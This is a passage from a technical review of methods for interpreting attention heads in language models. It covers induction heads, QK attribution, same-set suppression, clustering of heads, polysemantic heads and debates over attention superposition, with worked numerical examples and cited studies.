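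Suppose, as an extreme case, that the other 40% of the attention all went to that 16% of tokens. Their average lift would be 0.6 + 0.4/0.16, or 3.1, and every other token would have a lift of 0.6. The list would start with commas and newlines, because the head's main behaviour adds the same 0.6 to every token's lift and only the minor behaviour affects the order.

Researchers can also apply the label "previous-token head" too freely. Voita and colleagues called a head positional only if its largest weight fell at the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labelled a previous-token head. Those researchers had been studying one narrow task. Over 150 examples from the Pile, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

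Attention heads often attend to nearby tokens. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on extracts from four novels and sorted their attention into 12 categories, leaving out attention sinks. About 52% of the remaining attention went to the query token itself or to the 64 tokens before it. The previous token was the largest category for 214 heads.

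Few heads were specialists, however. The median head gave only 23% of its non-sink attention to its largest category. A head that attends to nearby tokens may also attend more to particular kinds of words among them, so these figures don't show how much of the attention depends on position alone.

### Heads that look for a repeat

An induction head's rule is about a match, and any token can take part in one. Consider a perfect induction head that attends from a token to whatever followed that token's most recent earlier occurrence, and to a sink if there was none. An occurrence of a word then receives 1 unit if the token before it appears again later in the text. Otherwise it receives nothing. Leaving out the sink, a token's mean attention is therefore:

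$$\text{Mean}(t) = \text{share of } t\text{'s occurrences whose preceding token recurs later}$$

In "the cat sat on the mat", "cat" receives attention because it follows "the", which recurs, and not because of the word "cat" itself. Words that tend to follow common tokens such as "the" get high scores, so the top of the list would probably contain many nouns. A reader could easily mistake the head for one that detects nouns.

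The usual test for these heads avoids vocabulary altogether. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a version that gives the model a sequence of *N* = 1,000 common tokens twice in a row and calculates an induction score:

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1}\alpha_{i,\,i-N+1}$$

Each term is the weight that a token in the second copy gives to the token after its first occurrence. A perfect induction head scores 1. If the 1,000 tokens are all different, each one receives exactly 1 unit of non-sink attention over its two occurrences. All the tokens therefore tie in the head's ranking, even though this is the text that identifies the head most clearly.

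A score for the rule a head follows is much more useful than a token ranking. Lin and Chanin sorted the 192 heads they counted in Qwen 3.5 0.8B by average induction score to find an example. When the name of a beetle, "Glenea anticepunctata", repeats in one text, the head they chose attends to the token after each earlier match. A reader wouldn't guess that rule from a list containing pieces of the beetle's name.

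### Splitting an attention score into features

To find out what a head is matching, researchers can look at the vectors it compares instead of the tokens. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a method called QK attribution, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. It has four steps:

1. Choose one query token and one key token in a real text.
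2. Write the vector at each position as a sum of active features, plus a constant and an error term for whatever the features miss.
3. Multiply out the two sums through the head's QK matrix.
4. List the resulting terms by size.

Ignoring normalisation, position and the usual scaling, the score is:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_a\sum_b u_a v_b\,(f_a W_{QK} f_b^{\top}) + \text{constant and error terms}$$

Here *u<sub>a</sub>* is the strength of feature *a* at the query token, *v<sub>b</sub>* is the strength of feature *b* at the key token, and *f* is a feature's direction. The part in brackets depends only on the model's parameters. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same decomposition and treats the bracketed part as a potential, which affects a score only when both features are active.

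One of Kamath and colleagues' examples is a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that later stops after "Aunt Mary". Claude Haiku 3.5 correctly continues with "Sue". For the heads that attend from the second "Mary" to "Sue", two kinds of match contribute independently. With invented numbers, the contributions might be:

| Query feature | Key feature: token after "Mary" | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle |
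| --- | --- | --- |
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.0 | 1.6 |

If the constant and error terms add 0.4, the whole score is 5.2. The large entries lie on the diagonal, as in the real example, where the cross terms were weak. A token pair would show only that "Mary" attended to "Sue", without separating the two reasons.

Kamath and colleagues also checked that such features matter. In a similar text about Aunt Sally, they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only in the relevant heads' computation of where to attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for an aunt. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, so the result doesn't show how much any single head contributed.

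QK attribution explains the score before the softmax, not the final weight. A token can receive a large weight because its own score is high or because every competing score is low. The method can also produce very long lists. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that the number of interactions can grow quadratically, so 50 active features at each position could produce 2,500 pairs.

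A token ranking can also miss the effect of position, because rotary encoding changes the attention score with distance and the features don't record this. Bushnaq and colleagues include distance by splitting the query and key matrices into small parts and calculating how strongly each pair of parts interacts at each distance. One pair accounted for much of the previous-token behaviour. Removing its contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in all the layer's heads where that attention had been moderate or strong.

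### Matching sounds and meanings

The rhyming head from the section on word clouds is a kind of induction head. It attends from "gleam" to the newline after "dream". When Luger and colleagues applied QK attribution, the top query feature represented an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the top key feature represented a newline after an "ee" sound. In a literal induction head, the query feature would represent the current token, and the key feature would represent the token after an earlier occurrence of it.

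The head differs from literal induction only in its looser matching. Its OV circuit works the same way, reading a newline and making the model more likely to write one.

Luger and colleagues call this "fuzzy induction" and found other examples in Claude Haiku 3.5. Some heads match words across languages, some match antonyms or terms for relatives such as "aunt" and "uncle", and others match the first item of one list with the first item of another. Literal copying was common among induction heads in the early layers, and looser matching was common in the middle layers. The ordinary induction score misses looser matches because it counts only identical tokens.

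Experiments on other models support the distinction. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues separated heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy the meanings of whole words. They inserted each head's output into a new text and measured which tokens became more likely. If a head made a word's later tokens more likely, as well as its next one, its output probably represented the whole word.

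In Llama-2-7B, ablating the token-copying heads quickly ruined the copying of nonsense. Ablating the meaning-copying heads damaged translation and tasks with synonyms and antonyms, but left token-level copying intact. Neither ablation had much effect on copying ordinary English words, which the model can copy by token or by meaning. On text where words repeat, both kinds of head could attend to the same tokens, so their rankings might look alike even though they copy different things.

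### A head that looks for the odd one out

The head whose top query and key tokens were mostly places, with some people and sports teams, is the clearest example of a ranking that is correct but incomplete. In one text, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although he is best known for playing for the Nets. The obvious description of the head, that places attend to related places and people, does not explain this difference.

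Luger and colleagues followed up this hint with sentences of their own. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences that each named five cities and stated that all of them were in one country, although only four were. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. They call this behaviour same-set suppression.

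The head's query and key vectors show how it works. Luger and colleagues collected query vectors for countries and key vectors for cities from simple sentences, and subtracted the average of each group. They then compared the vectors by cosine similarity:

| Comparison | Mean cosine similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other cities' keys | +0.01 |
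| Country and its own cities before the query and key matrices | +0.17 |

Countries and their cities start out slightly similar, and the head's matrices reverse the sign of that similarity, which lowers the scores of domestic cities. A foreign city then gets more attention even though its own score isn't raised. For example, if four domestic cities had scores of −1 and a foreign city had a score of 0, with no other tokens present, the softmax would give the foreign city 40% of the attention and each domestic city 15%.

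Averaging a token's score across sentences hides whether a city is domestic or foreign in each one. Paris is domestic in a sentence about France and foreign in a sentence about Japan. If every city in a set of test sentences were foreign equally often, they could all get similar scores, and the ranking would look like a list of places.

The rule still explains only part of what the head does. When Luger and colleagues went back to ordinary text, they found examples that had nothing to do with places and others where all the places were in the same region. In many cases they couldn't easily tell whether the rule applied.

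Kamath and colleagues found another kind of comparison in the same model. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others if they don't. Increasing a "red" feature and reducing a "yellow" one in the input to these heads' queries changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. A token ranking for one of these heads might mix fruit, colours and numbers without showing that the head checks whether two things match.

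### Why "Ivory" attended to "a"

The place head also had a strange top example. In a text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", attended to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. That "a" has no connection with Ivory Coast, so a reader checking examples would probably dismiss the case as noise.

QK attribution gave a more specific explanation. The strongest pair matched an Ivory Coast feature at the query token with a Zambian feature at "a". The text was mostly about Zambia and mentioned Ivory Coast once, so the head was again linking something that fitted with something that didn't. (The roles were reversed, since the test sentences had a country attending to a city that didn't belong.)

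Luger and colleagues tested this by changing the country in the text:

| Query token | Attention to "a" |
| --- | --- |
| Ivory | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the Zambian capital | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The low values for Zambia and Lusaka fit same-set suppression. But most other countries also gave "a" much less attention than "Ivory" did, so the rule explains the gap between 0.08 and 0.27 better than it explains the original 0.87.

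Luger and colleagues still had to explain how "a" came to carry information about Zambia. The only earlier Zambian word was "chikumbuso", the name of a nonprofit organisation. They ranked the model's other heads by their attention from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer that attended there. That head's OV circuit wrote the Zambian features into the vector at "a". The place head then read those features when it computed the key vector for "a".

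A token ranking would assign the attention weight of 0.87 to the vocabulary entry "a". No frequency correction could fix this, because the information that attracted the attention came from another word. The problem should be greater in later layers, where more heads could already have moved information between positions. It also affects lists of attended words that look sensible, since a place name may attract attention because of information an earlier head wrote to its position.

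### A rule without a precise description

The answer selection head, which researchers first identified from its role in multiple-choice questions, is even harder to summarise. Kamath and colleagues studied a question about when World War II ended, where the right answer is option B. A "correct answer" feature is active at that option, and the relevant heads match it with a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. Weakening the "correct answer" feature at option B and adding it to another option could change the model's choice.

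Luger and colleagues found the same general arrangement on ordinary text in very different settings, such as classifying sentiment or following a dialogue between two speakers. The key features marked some content as relevant, the query features indicated that the model was about to produce such content, and the OV circuit copied it. But each of the three settings had its own set of features. For example, the multiple-choice query feature never occurred with the sentiment key feature.

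The head could still have either many functions with a similar structure or one function that covers them all. To investigate, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that landed close to it. These features also marked content as relevant in some way. They were nearly unrelated in the residual stream, but the key matrix mapped them close together. The query side gave a similar result.

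This fits their guess that the head has one general function, though they still could not describe it precisely. A token ranking is unlikely to provide that description, because the role of the relevant content matters more than which tokens it contains. That content can be an answer letter in one text and a speaker's name in the next.

### A different focus in each text

A head's focus can also change from one text to another. In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) studied this in BERT using the heads' output vectors rather than their attention weights. For each 128-token text, they calculated the dot product between a head's outputs at every pair of positions and kept the highest values.

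Most of a head's strongest pairs shared one token. Across 1,000 texts, the 12 heads in a layer tended to centre on different tokens within the same text. In a passage about airport policing, one head mostly linked mentions of "airport" to each other, while another linked "war", "central" and "government".

If attention weights behaved the same way, averaging over texts would hide the pattern. Suppose "airport" had a lift of 10 in a text where it occurred 5 times, and a lift of 1 in its other 95 occurrences. Its combined lift would be 1.45. A head could therefore attend strongly to a few tokens in every text and still have a nearly flat ranking.

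The study doesn't establish that this happens, because two output vectors can be similar without either token attending to the other. It does show another weakness of attention summaries. In BERT's last layers, nearly all the heads had similar attention maps, with most of the weight on full stops and commas that separate sentences. Their token rankings would probably be similar too, even though their outputs centred on different words.

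### What better summaries can recover

Ranking query–key pairs is the smallest change to a token ranking. For a perfect previous-token head, the average attention from token *s* to token *t* is the share of *s*'s occurrences that come directly after *t*. The list would therefore contain pairs from fixed phrases. Applied to texts that repeat "United States of America", a pair ranking could tell apart three heads with uninformative token rankings:

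| Head | Example of a high-ranking pair | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token head | "States" attends to "United" | 1 |
| Head that looks two back | "America" attends to "States" | 2 |
| Induction head | "United" attends to "States" | Depends on the gap between repeats |

The pairs could still mislead a reader, because all three lists would look like the work of a head that recognises names or set phrases. The reader would have to notice the order of the words to find the real rule. For same-set suppression, the top of the list would contain countries paired with various foreign cities. The more revealing pairs, such as France with Paris and France with Lyon, would have unusually low scores, so a summary should also show pairs that receive much less attention than expected. Pairs also miss copy suppression, as the previous section explained.

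A histogram of the distance between query and key tokens shows positional rules immediately. *exBERT* had one in 2019, and Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-12B* page places a distance distribution beside the top query tokens, top key tokens and top sequences. A perfect previous-token head produces a single bar at 1, and one that always attends two tokens back produces a single bar at 2. An induction head attends at no fixed distance, so its histogram is spread out, as it would be for many heads that respond to meaning. Oskin's results suggest that sharp spikes will be uncommon.

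Examples in context can reveal patterns that word clouds and token rankings miss. Vig and Belinkov ranked sentences by the largest attention weight in each and found a GPT-2 head that helps to write acronyms. As the model writes an acronym, the head attends to the part of the full phrase that supplies the next letters. A token ranking would list fragments of names and capital letters.

Vig and Belinkov also found that most heads captured several types of pattern, so a few strong examples could miss some of them. Luger and colleagues specify that HeadVis samples texts from ten activation bands, from weakest to strongest, which reduces this risk. But more examples wouldn't have explained why "Ivory" attended to "a", because the reason wasn't visible in the words.

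Custom sentences are better for testing a specific guess because a researcher can change one word and keep the rest the same. They gave the clearest evidence for same-set suppression. But the researcher needs a guess to start with, and a rule that works in 98% of artificial sentences may cover only a small part of ordinary text. A sensible next step is to return to randomly chosen examples and count how many the rule explains.

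Language models can now write and run these tests themselves. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 tools for inspecting attention and changing a model's internal activity, and it averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. Its descriptions matched those of human researchers about as well as descriptions it wrote from a fixed set of results, so the extra experiments did not consistently help. Haklay and colleagues note that this comparison is flawed because the human descriptions included the supposed previous-token head in Pythia, so an agent could lose marks for describing a head correctly.

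## Interpreting many heads together

The Neuronpedia release that Lin and Chanin announced in June 2026 covers more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models, and each head's page lists its top query tokens and top key tokens. Reading each page for one minute would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, and the reader would have to remember thousands of lists to notice which ones were alike. Researchers instead use a metric to choose which heads to read, or have a program sort the attention patterns into groups.

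### Choosing heads by a metric

Neuronpedia's Head Finder lists the heads in a model that score highest on a chosen precomputed metric. HeadVis draws every head as a point on a scatter plot, and the user chooses what the two axes and the colour represent. Plotting layer against induction score, for example, separates the strongest induction heads from the rest.

The metrics that Luger and colleagues list for HeadVis also include a previous-token score and entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For one query token, entropy is usually defined as:

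$$H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\log_2\alpha_{ij}$$

A row with all its attention on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and a row with four equal weights has an entropy of 2 bits. A perfect previous-token head and a head that always attends to an attention sink both have an entropy of 0, because entropy doesn't measure where the attention goes. Plotting entropy against the previous-token score would separate them.

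Scores with the same name can come from different tests. HeadVis calculates the induction score on ordinary text by averaging a head's attention in places where literal copying would apply. *Induction Mosaic*, which maps the induction heads in about 40 open models, uses repeated random tokens instead. It draws one heatmap per model, with a cell for each head.

The choice of test can change which heads rank first. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compared two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. When only one token before the predicted token matched an earlier passage, head 5 scored about 0.7 and head 1 less than 0.3. When two or more tokens matched, head 1 scored over 0.7.

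They then found longer matches in ordinary text and changed one token so that only one still matched. Head 1's average induction score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5 still scored 0.43. A finder based on single-token matches would rank head 1 low, and one based on long repeated sequences would probably give both heads high scores and miss the difference.

A metric also detects only the behaviour it was designed to measure. A researcher who doesn't know what to look for needs a way to group heads by what they have in common.

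### Grouping heads by distance

*How Far Does BERT Look At* (Guan, Leng and Li, 2020) describes each of the 384 heads in BERT-large with 21 numbers, averaged over 1,000 samples from a question-answering dataset. Four of the numbers measure attention to commas, to full stops and to each of BERT's two special tokens. One measures each token's attention to itself, and the other 16 measure attention to tokens in successive ranges of distance.

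They then grouped the heads with k-means, which assigns each head to the group with the nearest average and recalculates the averages until the groups stop changing. To see what each group contributes, they deleted its attention or replaced it with equal weights for all tokens. Before these changes, the model answered 82.9% of questions correctly.

| Group | Share of heads | Where attention mostly goes | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy with equal weights |
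| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 26% | Many tokens, including distant ones | 79.9% | 74.7% |
| Diagonal | 26% | Nearby tokens | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Dense and vertical | 34% | Distant tokens, special tokens and punctuation | 73.3% | 9.1% |
| Vertical | 13% | Special tokens and punctuation | 81.4% | 53.2% |

The model barely works without the diagonal heads. Deleting the vertical heads lowers performance by only 1.4 percentage points, but making them attend evenly lowers it by almost 30. This fits the earlier evidence on attention sinks, since an inactive head does little harm unless it is forced to attend to ordinary tokens.

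The grouping into four was stable. When Guan and colleagues repeated it ten times using random halves of the data, about 95% of the assignments stayed the same. Groupings into three or five were also stable, but people couldn't distinguish the resulting patterns, so the choice of four partly reflects what people can recognise.

These groups carry little information about vocabulary. A head that links adjectives to nouns and one that links verbs to their objects would probably both count as diagonal if the words were close together. Token rankings could distinguish these heads, and would be more useful within a group than across the whole model.

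### Maps of queries and keys

*AttentionViz*, a 2023 tool by Yeh and colleagues, plots each head's query and key vectors on one map, so every token appears as two points. A query point should lie close to the key points it would attend to strongly. Raw vectors often don't produce this layout, because a head's queries and keys may occupy separate regions or have very different lengths.

Two adjustments reduce the problem without changing any attention weights. Adding the same vector *v* to every key changes each attention score like this:

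$$q\cdot(k_j+v) = q\cdot k_j + q\cdot v$$

The extra term is the same for every key token in the row, so the softmax cancels it. The tool can therefore shift the keys so that their centre matches that of the queries. It can also multiply all the queries by a constant and divide all the keys by the same constant, which leaves their dot products unchanged.

After these adjustments, the distance between a query and a key had an average rank correlation of −0.94 with their dot product in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2. A correlation of −1 would be ideal, since higher dot products go with shorter distances. Flattening the 64-dimensional vectors into a two- or three-dimensional map distorts the distances further.

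The opening screen shows a grid of maps for all 144 heads of BERT or GPT-2 small, based on 200 sentences. In some BERT heads, the points form a spiral, with tokens later in the sentence closer to the centre. In one of these heads, tokens tend to attend to the next token. Small clumps of points also indicate attention by position. Where queries and keys overlap heavily, tokens typically attend to themselves and to other occurrences of the same word.

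A user can also search for a word and see where it appears on every map. If the matches on a head's map form one cluster, the head probably responds to meaning, and if they scatter, it probably responds to position. This helps with the heads whose token rankings are least informative. Users still have to compare the maps by eye, which is feasible for 144 heads but not for 36,000.

### Finding patterns automatically

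In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise attention patterns without giving it a list of features to look for. The model, AP-MAE, treats an attention matrix as a greyscale image. During training, it receives half of the image and has to reconstruct the other half, so it must learn which shapes tend to occur.

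The images came from StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters filling gaps in Java files. Java's strict syntax made it easy to collect thousands of similar tasks from real code. Katzy and colleagues cut each input to 256 tokens and trained on 72 million attention matrices in less than 100 GPU hours. Before training, they took the logarithm of the attention weights, because otherwise a few very large weights spoiled the reconstruction.

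AP-MAE also worked fairly well on models it hadn't seen. Its average error was 0.0071 to 0.0076 on matrices from the StarCoder2 model used in its training, and 0.0076 to 0.0101 on those from the other two. One trained version might therefore work on several related models.

To find recurring patterns, they gave StarCoder2 10,000 inputs for each of 11 tasks, such as choosing an operator or closing a bracket. One task used random tokens as a control. This produced 110,000 matrices per head, or 211 million for the largest model. That was too many to cluster together, so they clustered each head's matrices separately. The clusters therefore show when a head behaves similarly on different inputs, but not which heads resemble each other.

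Some clusters had diagonal lines like those of induction heads, and others had vertical lines, which appear when many query tokens attend to the same key token. Katzy and colleagues also found nested squares that they had not seen described before. The squares disappeared with random tokens as input, so they probably reflect structure in the code.

Most heads in the 3-billion-parameter model produced only a few clusters, while many in the 7-billion-parameter model produced a wide variety, especially in later layers. A head with many clusters may perform several functions, but the count could be too high because AP-MAE, which compares whole images, sometimes put similar squares into different clusters when they differed in scale.

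The clusters contained some information about whether StarCoder2 would answer correctly. A classifier that saw only which cluster each head's matrix belonged to was right 55% to 70% of the time, on data where guessing would be right 50% of the time. It did best at predicting whether the 15-billion-parameter model would end a line correctly.

Katzy and colleagues then switched off the heads that mattered most to the classifier. In the best case, the model gained a net 271 correct answers in 2,000 attempts, or 13.6 percentage points. Half of those attempts had originally failed, which left more room for improvement than on tasks the model usually gets right. Performance collapsed when they switched off too many heads, often a few hundred.

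Removing a few heads improved accuracy whether the classifier associated them with right answers or wrong ones. Researchers can therefore use the classifier's importance values to help choose which heads to study, but not to identify which heads cause mistakes.

AP-MAE doesn't receive the tokens themselves. A vertical line shows that one token attracts attention, but not whether that token is a bracket or a variable name. A separate token ranking for each cluster would provide that information.

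### Why different heads can have similar lists

Token rankings are less useful for comparing heads if most heads attend to the same tokens. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *ProxyAttn*, measured this overlap in Llama 3.1 8B on texts of about 8,000 tokens, taken from a test in which the model must find a fact hidden in filler. They added up the attention that one head gave to the 1,024 tokens another head attended to most.

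The totals were very high for most pairs of heads, except in the first layer, where attention is spread more widely. A single ranking based on the average of all heads also captured most of each head's attention. Heads differed mainly in how sharply they concentrated on the top tokens.

Attention sinks could account for much of the overlap. Suppose two heads each give 80% of their attention to the start-of-text token and divide the other 20% among different tokens. Both heads' top tokens include the start token, so the overlap is at least 80%. Barbero and colleagues found that nearly half the heads in this Llama model give the start token that much attention. The 1,024 tokens also make up about an eighth of the text, whereas a typical list has only 10 or 20 tokens.

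ProxyAttn uses some of the similarity between heads to speed up a model. It calculates detailed scores for a few averaged heads and uses them to decide which blocks of text the other heads can skip. For Llama, one averaged head represented all 32 in a layer. At one setting, the model skipped 69% of its attention blocks and scored 90.2 on a long-text benchmark, compared with 89.5 with full attention. But the method only requires that roughly the same blocks be important for each head, and the heads may still attend most to different tokens within those blocks.

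Wang and colleagues measured positions in individual texts, whereas a token ranking combines all occurrences of a vocabulary entry. Their result still suggests that uncorrected lists for different heads could look alike. Maiorca and colleagues' finding that attention summed over heads mostly reflects the text suggests the same. Comparing each token's score with its average across the other heads removes what the heads have in common.

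A summary should also show how concentrated each head's attention is. Two heads could have the same top ten tokens in the same order, even though those tokens receive 90% of one head's non-sink attention and only 15% of the other's.

### A head with three jobs

Comparing and grouping heads becomes harder when a single head has several jobs. The clearest example is the line width head in Claude Haiku 3.5, which Luger and colleagues re-examined after earlier work had linked it to counting characters. They identified three behaviours in ordinary text:

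| Behaviour | Query token | Key token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring line width | A newline | The previous newline |
| Joining split years | "776" in 1776 | "1" |
| Joining split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

Heads in the previous layer, which count characters, help with the first behaviour. The three behaviours together account for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues saw.

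Tokens that look different to a person may produce similar vectors inside a head, so three apparent behaviours could be one. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the query, key and output vectors for token pairs where the head's output was large. They plotted each set using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which vectors vary most, and coloured the points using simple rules. To count as a year, for example, a pair needed "1" as the key token and the three-digit number right after it as the query token.

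The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. PCA doesn't sort points into groups and didn't use the colours, so the clear separation is good evidence that the head processes the three cases differently. Luger and colleagues still treat PCA as a source of hypotheses. Vectors can vary in ways that don't affect attention, and two behaviours may differ only in directions the plot leaves out.

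Identifying the three behaviours also didn't define them precisely. This head responds strongly to split years only from 1000 to 1986, but QK attribution didn't reveal that limit. In individual examples, QK attribution matched a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed, which seemed to fit every year up to 1999.

The answer selection head's vectors, by contrast, formed one continuous cloud. This fits the guess that the head has a single general function, although PCA could have missed a division. A stronger test would be to build three separate heads, each with one of the line width head's behaviours, and check whether together they reproduce the original. Luger and colleagues propose this as future work.

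### A survey of 144 heads

Kissane and colleagues estimated how common such heads are by examining all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn many features and describe each vector as a sum of a few of them. They trained one for each layer on the combined outputs of its 12 heads, taken before the layer's final output matrix.

Each feature's direction therefore consists of 12 sections, one for each head. The length of a section indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. The share of feature *i* that belongs to head *k* is:

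$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j\|d_{i,j}\|}$$

If a feature's sections have lengths of 0.6 for one head, 0.2 for another and 0 for the rest, the first head's share is 75%. For each head, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features with the largest shares. One of the researchers then used texts that activated each feature to look for common themes.

For 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 heads, or 90%, had unrelated features, hence the estimate that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic. The early layers mostly had features for individual tokens and short phrases. Features became more abstract in the middle layers and less abstract again in the final layers.

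The researchers checked one case without using the autoencoder. Head 2 in layer 10 had features for copying digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and for completing web addresses. They wrote test texts for each task and ablated the heads in that layer one at a time. Removing head 2 hurt performance the most on both tasks.

The 90% figure is still a rough estimate. It may be too high, because a single unrelated feature among the ten excluded a head from the 14 candidates, even if that feature was an artefact of the autoencoder. In a sample of 30 features from each layer, about 80% were interpretable on average. The figure may also be too low, because ten features may be too few to reveal a rare second function, so some of the 14 could be polysemantic too.

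The count also depends on what counts as one job. A head that copies names might have separate features for "John", "Mary" and "Paris", which could be one copying job or two, one for people and one for places. The features describe only what the head writes, so they don't show whether one rule or several determine where it attends.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It splits each head's query, key and value matrices into separate directions and has a language model describe them. Single heads had several interpretations. The paper also warns that automatic methods can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions, so several descriptions alone don't prove that a head has several functions.

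### How a short list can hide a job

In an invented example, a researcher collects the 1,000 strongest query–key pairs for a head. In 800 of them the key token is one of ten cities, and in the other 200 it is one of the 12 months. Counting the key tokens gives these results:

| Summary | Most frequent key tokens |
| --- | --- |
| One list of ten | Paris 130, London 120, Rome 100, Tokyo 90, Madrid 80, Cairo 70, Berlin 60, Lima 55, Oslo 50, Delhi 45 |
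| Group A (800 pairs) | Paris 130, London 120, Rome 100, Tokyo 90, Madrid 80 |
| Group B (200 pairs) | March 30, June 25, April 20, July 20, October 18 |

A fifth of the pairs involve months, but the highest-ranked month, "March", comes 11th, so anyone reading only the top ten would call this a city head. Clustering the pairs before counting gives the months their own list, and the cluster sizes show that months are the smaller group.

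A ranked list of tokens can also miss a head's most common job. Suppose 60% of another head's strongest pairs join the pieces of split words, spread evenly over 3,000 different key tokens, and 5% join split years, all with "1" as the key token. Each word piece would account for only 0.02% of the pairs, while "1" would account for 5% and could easily come first. Ranking by mean attention wouldn't move word pieces down the list for being so varied, but it would still favour whichever job had the higher average weights.

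The clustering should use the head's query and key vectors, because grouping tokens by meaning can make one positional rule look like several, as with the head that attends to whatever follows a comma. The vectors are more likely to show what the cases have in common, although they may also differ in ways irrelevant to the rule.

A clustering program set to find two groups will always produce two, even when the data form a continuous cloud, as they do for the answer selection head. Repeating the clustering on half the data, as Guan and colleagues did, shows whether the groups are stable. Ablating the head on examples from each group would show whether it affects the model's predictions in both. Sampling only the pairs with the strongest attention may miss a job the head does with weaker weights, so the sample should include some pairs with moderate weights.

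### Jobs spread across heads

The survey of GPT-2 small selected features that belonged mostly to one head, so it could easily miss computation that several heads share. Bushnaq and colleagues avoided this limitation by splitting a small model's parameters into parts that can extend across all six heads in a layer.

The method writes each parameter matrix as a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents. It searches for a set in which only a few are needed for any given token and the others can be removed with little harm, even when an algorithm chooses the most damaging combination to remove. The whole model ended up with about 10,000 active subcomponents, with an average of 205 in use at each position.

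Most of the query and key subcomponents in the model's second layer had some weight in all six heads. Bushnaq and colleagues call this only weak evidence that the heads work together, since a small weight may have no effect. The pair of subcomponents described in the previous section is stronger evidence, because removing it disrupts attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Ablating any of the layer's other query subcomponents did not visibly change that attention.

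The heads involved mostly seem to read different information from those recent tokens. Using several heads may therefore let the layer pass on more information than a single head could, although the measured differences were small.

Other functions are concentrated in fewer heads. One pair of subcomponents links verbs such as "is" and "seems" back to "it". The pair's effect is strongest in one head, weaker in a second and almost absent from the other four. The pair sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

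The decomposition is far from perfect. When Bushnaq and colleagues randomly weakened the subcomponents that should have been unnecessary, the model predicted text only as well as the original had after 27% of its training. When they searched harder for damaging combinations, the model's output became very different from the original's. Larger models may also distribute computation differently.

### What counts as attention superposition

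In May 2026, Luger and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM" of attention superposition. This may seem to contradict the evidence that heads share work, but the two groups set different conditions for using the term:

| | What the term requires |
| --- | --- |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | A layer performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them across |
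| Luger and colleagues | A behaviour is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several are viewed together |

The heads that help to attend to recent tokens share one computation, so the work is distributed, but it doesn't meet the first condition. It doesn't clearly meet the second either, because one of those heads is recognisable by itself as a previous-token head. For the same reason, Luger and colleagues exclude a group of line-breaking heads that carry out a complex task together but can each be understood separately.

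Polysemanticity doesn't establish superposition either. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it has two meanings, the model needs other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write unrelated information in different directions, which later layers can separate without using another head's output. Luger and colleagues don't know whether the line width head does its three jobs alone or shares them with other heads.

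In *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 update, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier sounded more confident, reporting "significant evidence of attention superposition". They trained a 100,000-feature replacement for an attention layer, in which each feature could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The restricted features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

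This comparison shows that features spanning several heads describe a layer more efficiently. Luger and colleagues now want to see a particular behaviour that is unreadable in each head but clear in the group, and the comparison doesn't identify one. The two statements are compatible, but the later one sets a higher standard.

Jermyn and colleagues also found signs of sharing between layers. They trained one autoencoder on value vectors from layers 4 and 10 together and compared it with separate autoencoders for each layer. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features to reach the same error, so studying all the heads in one layer could still miss part of a computation.

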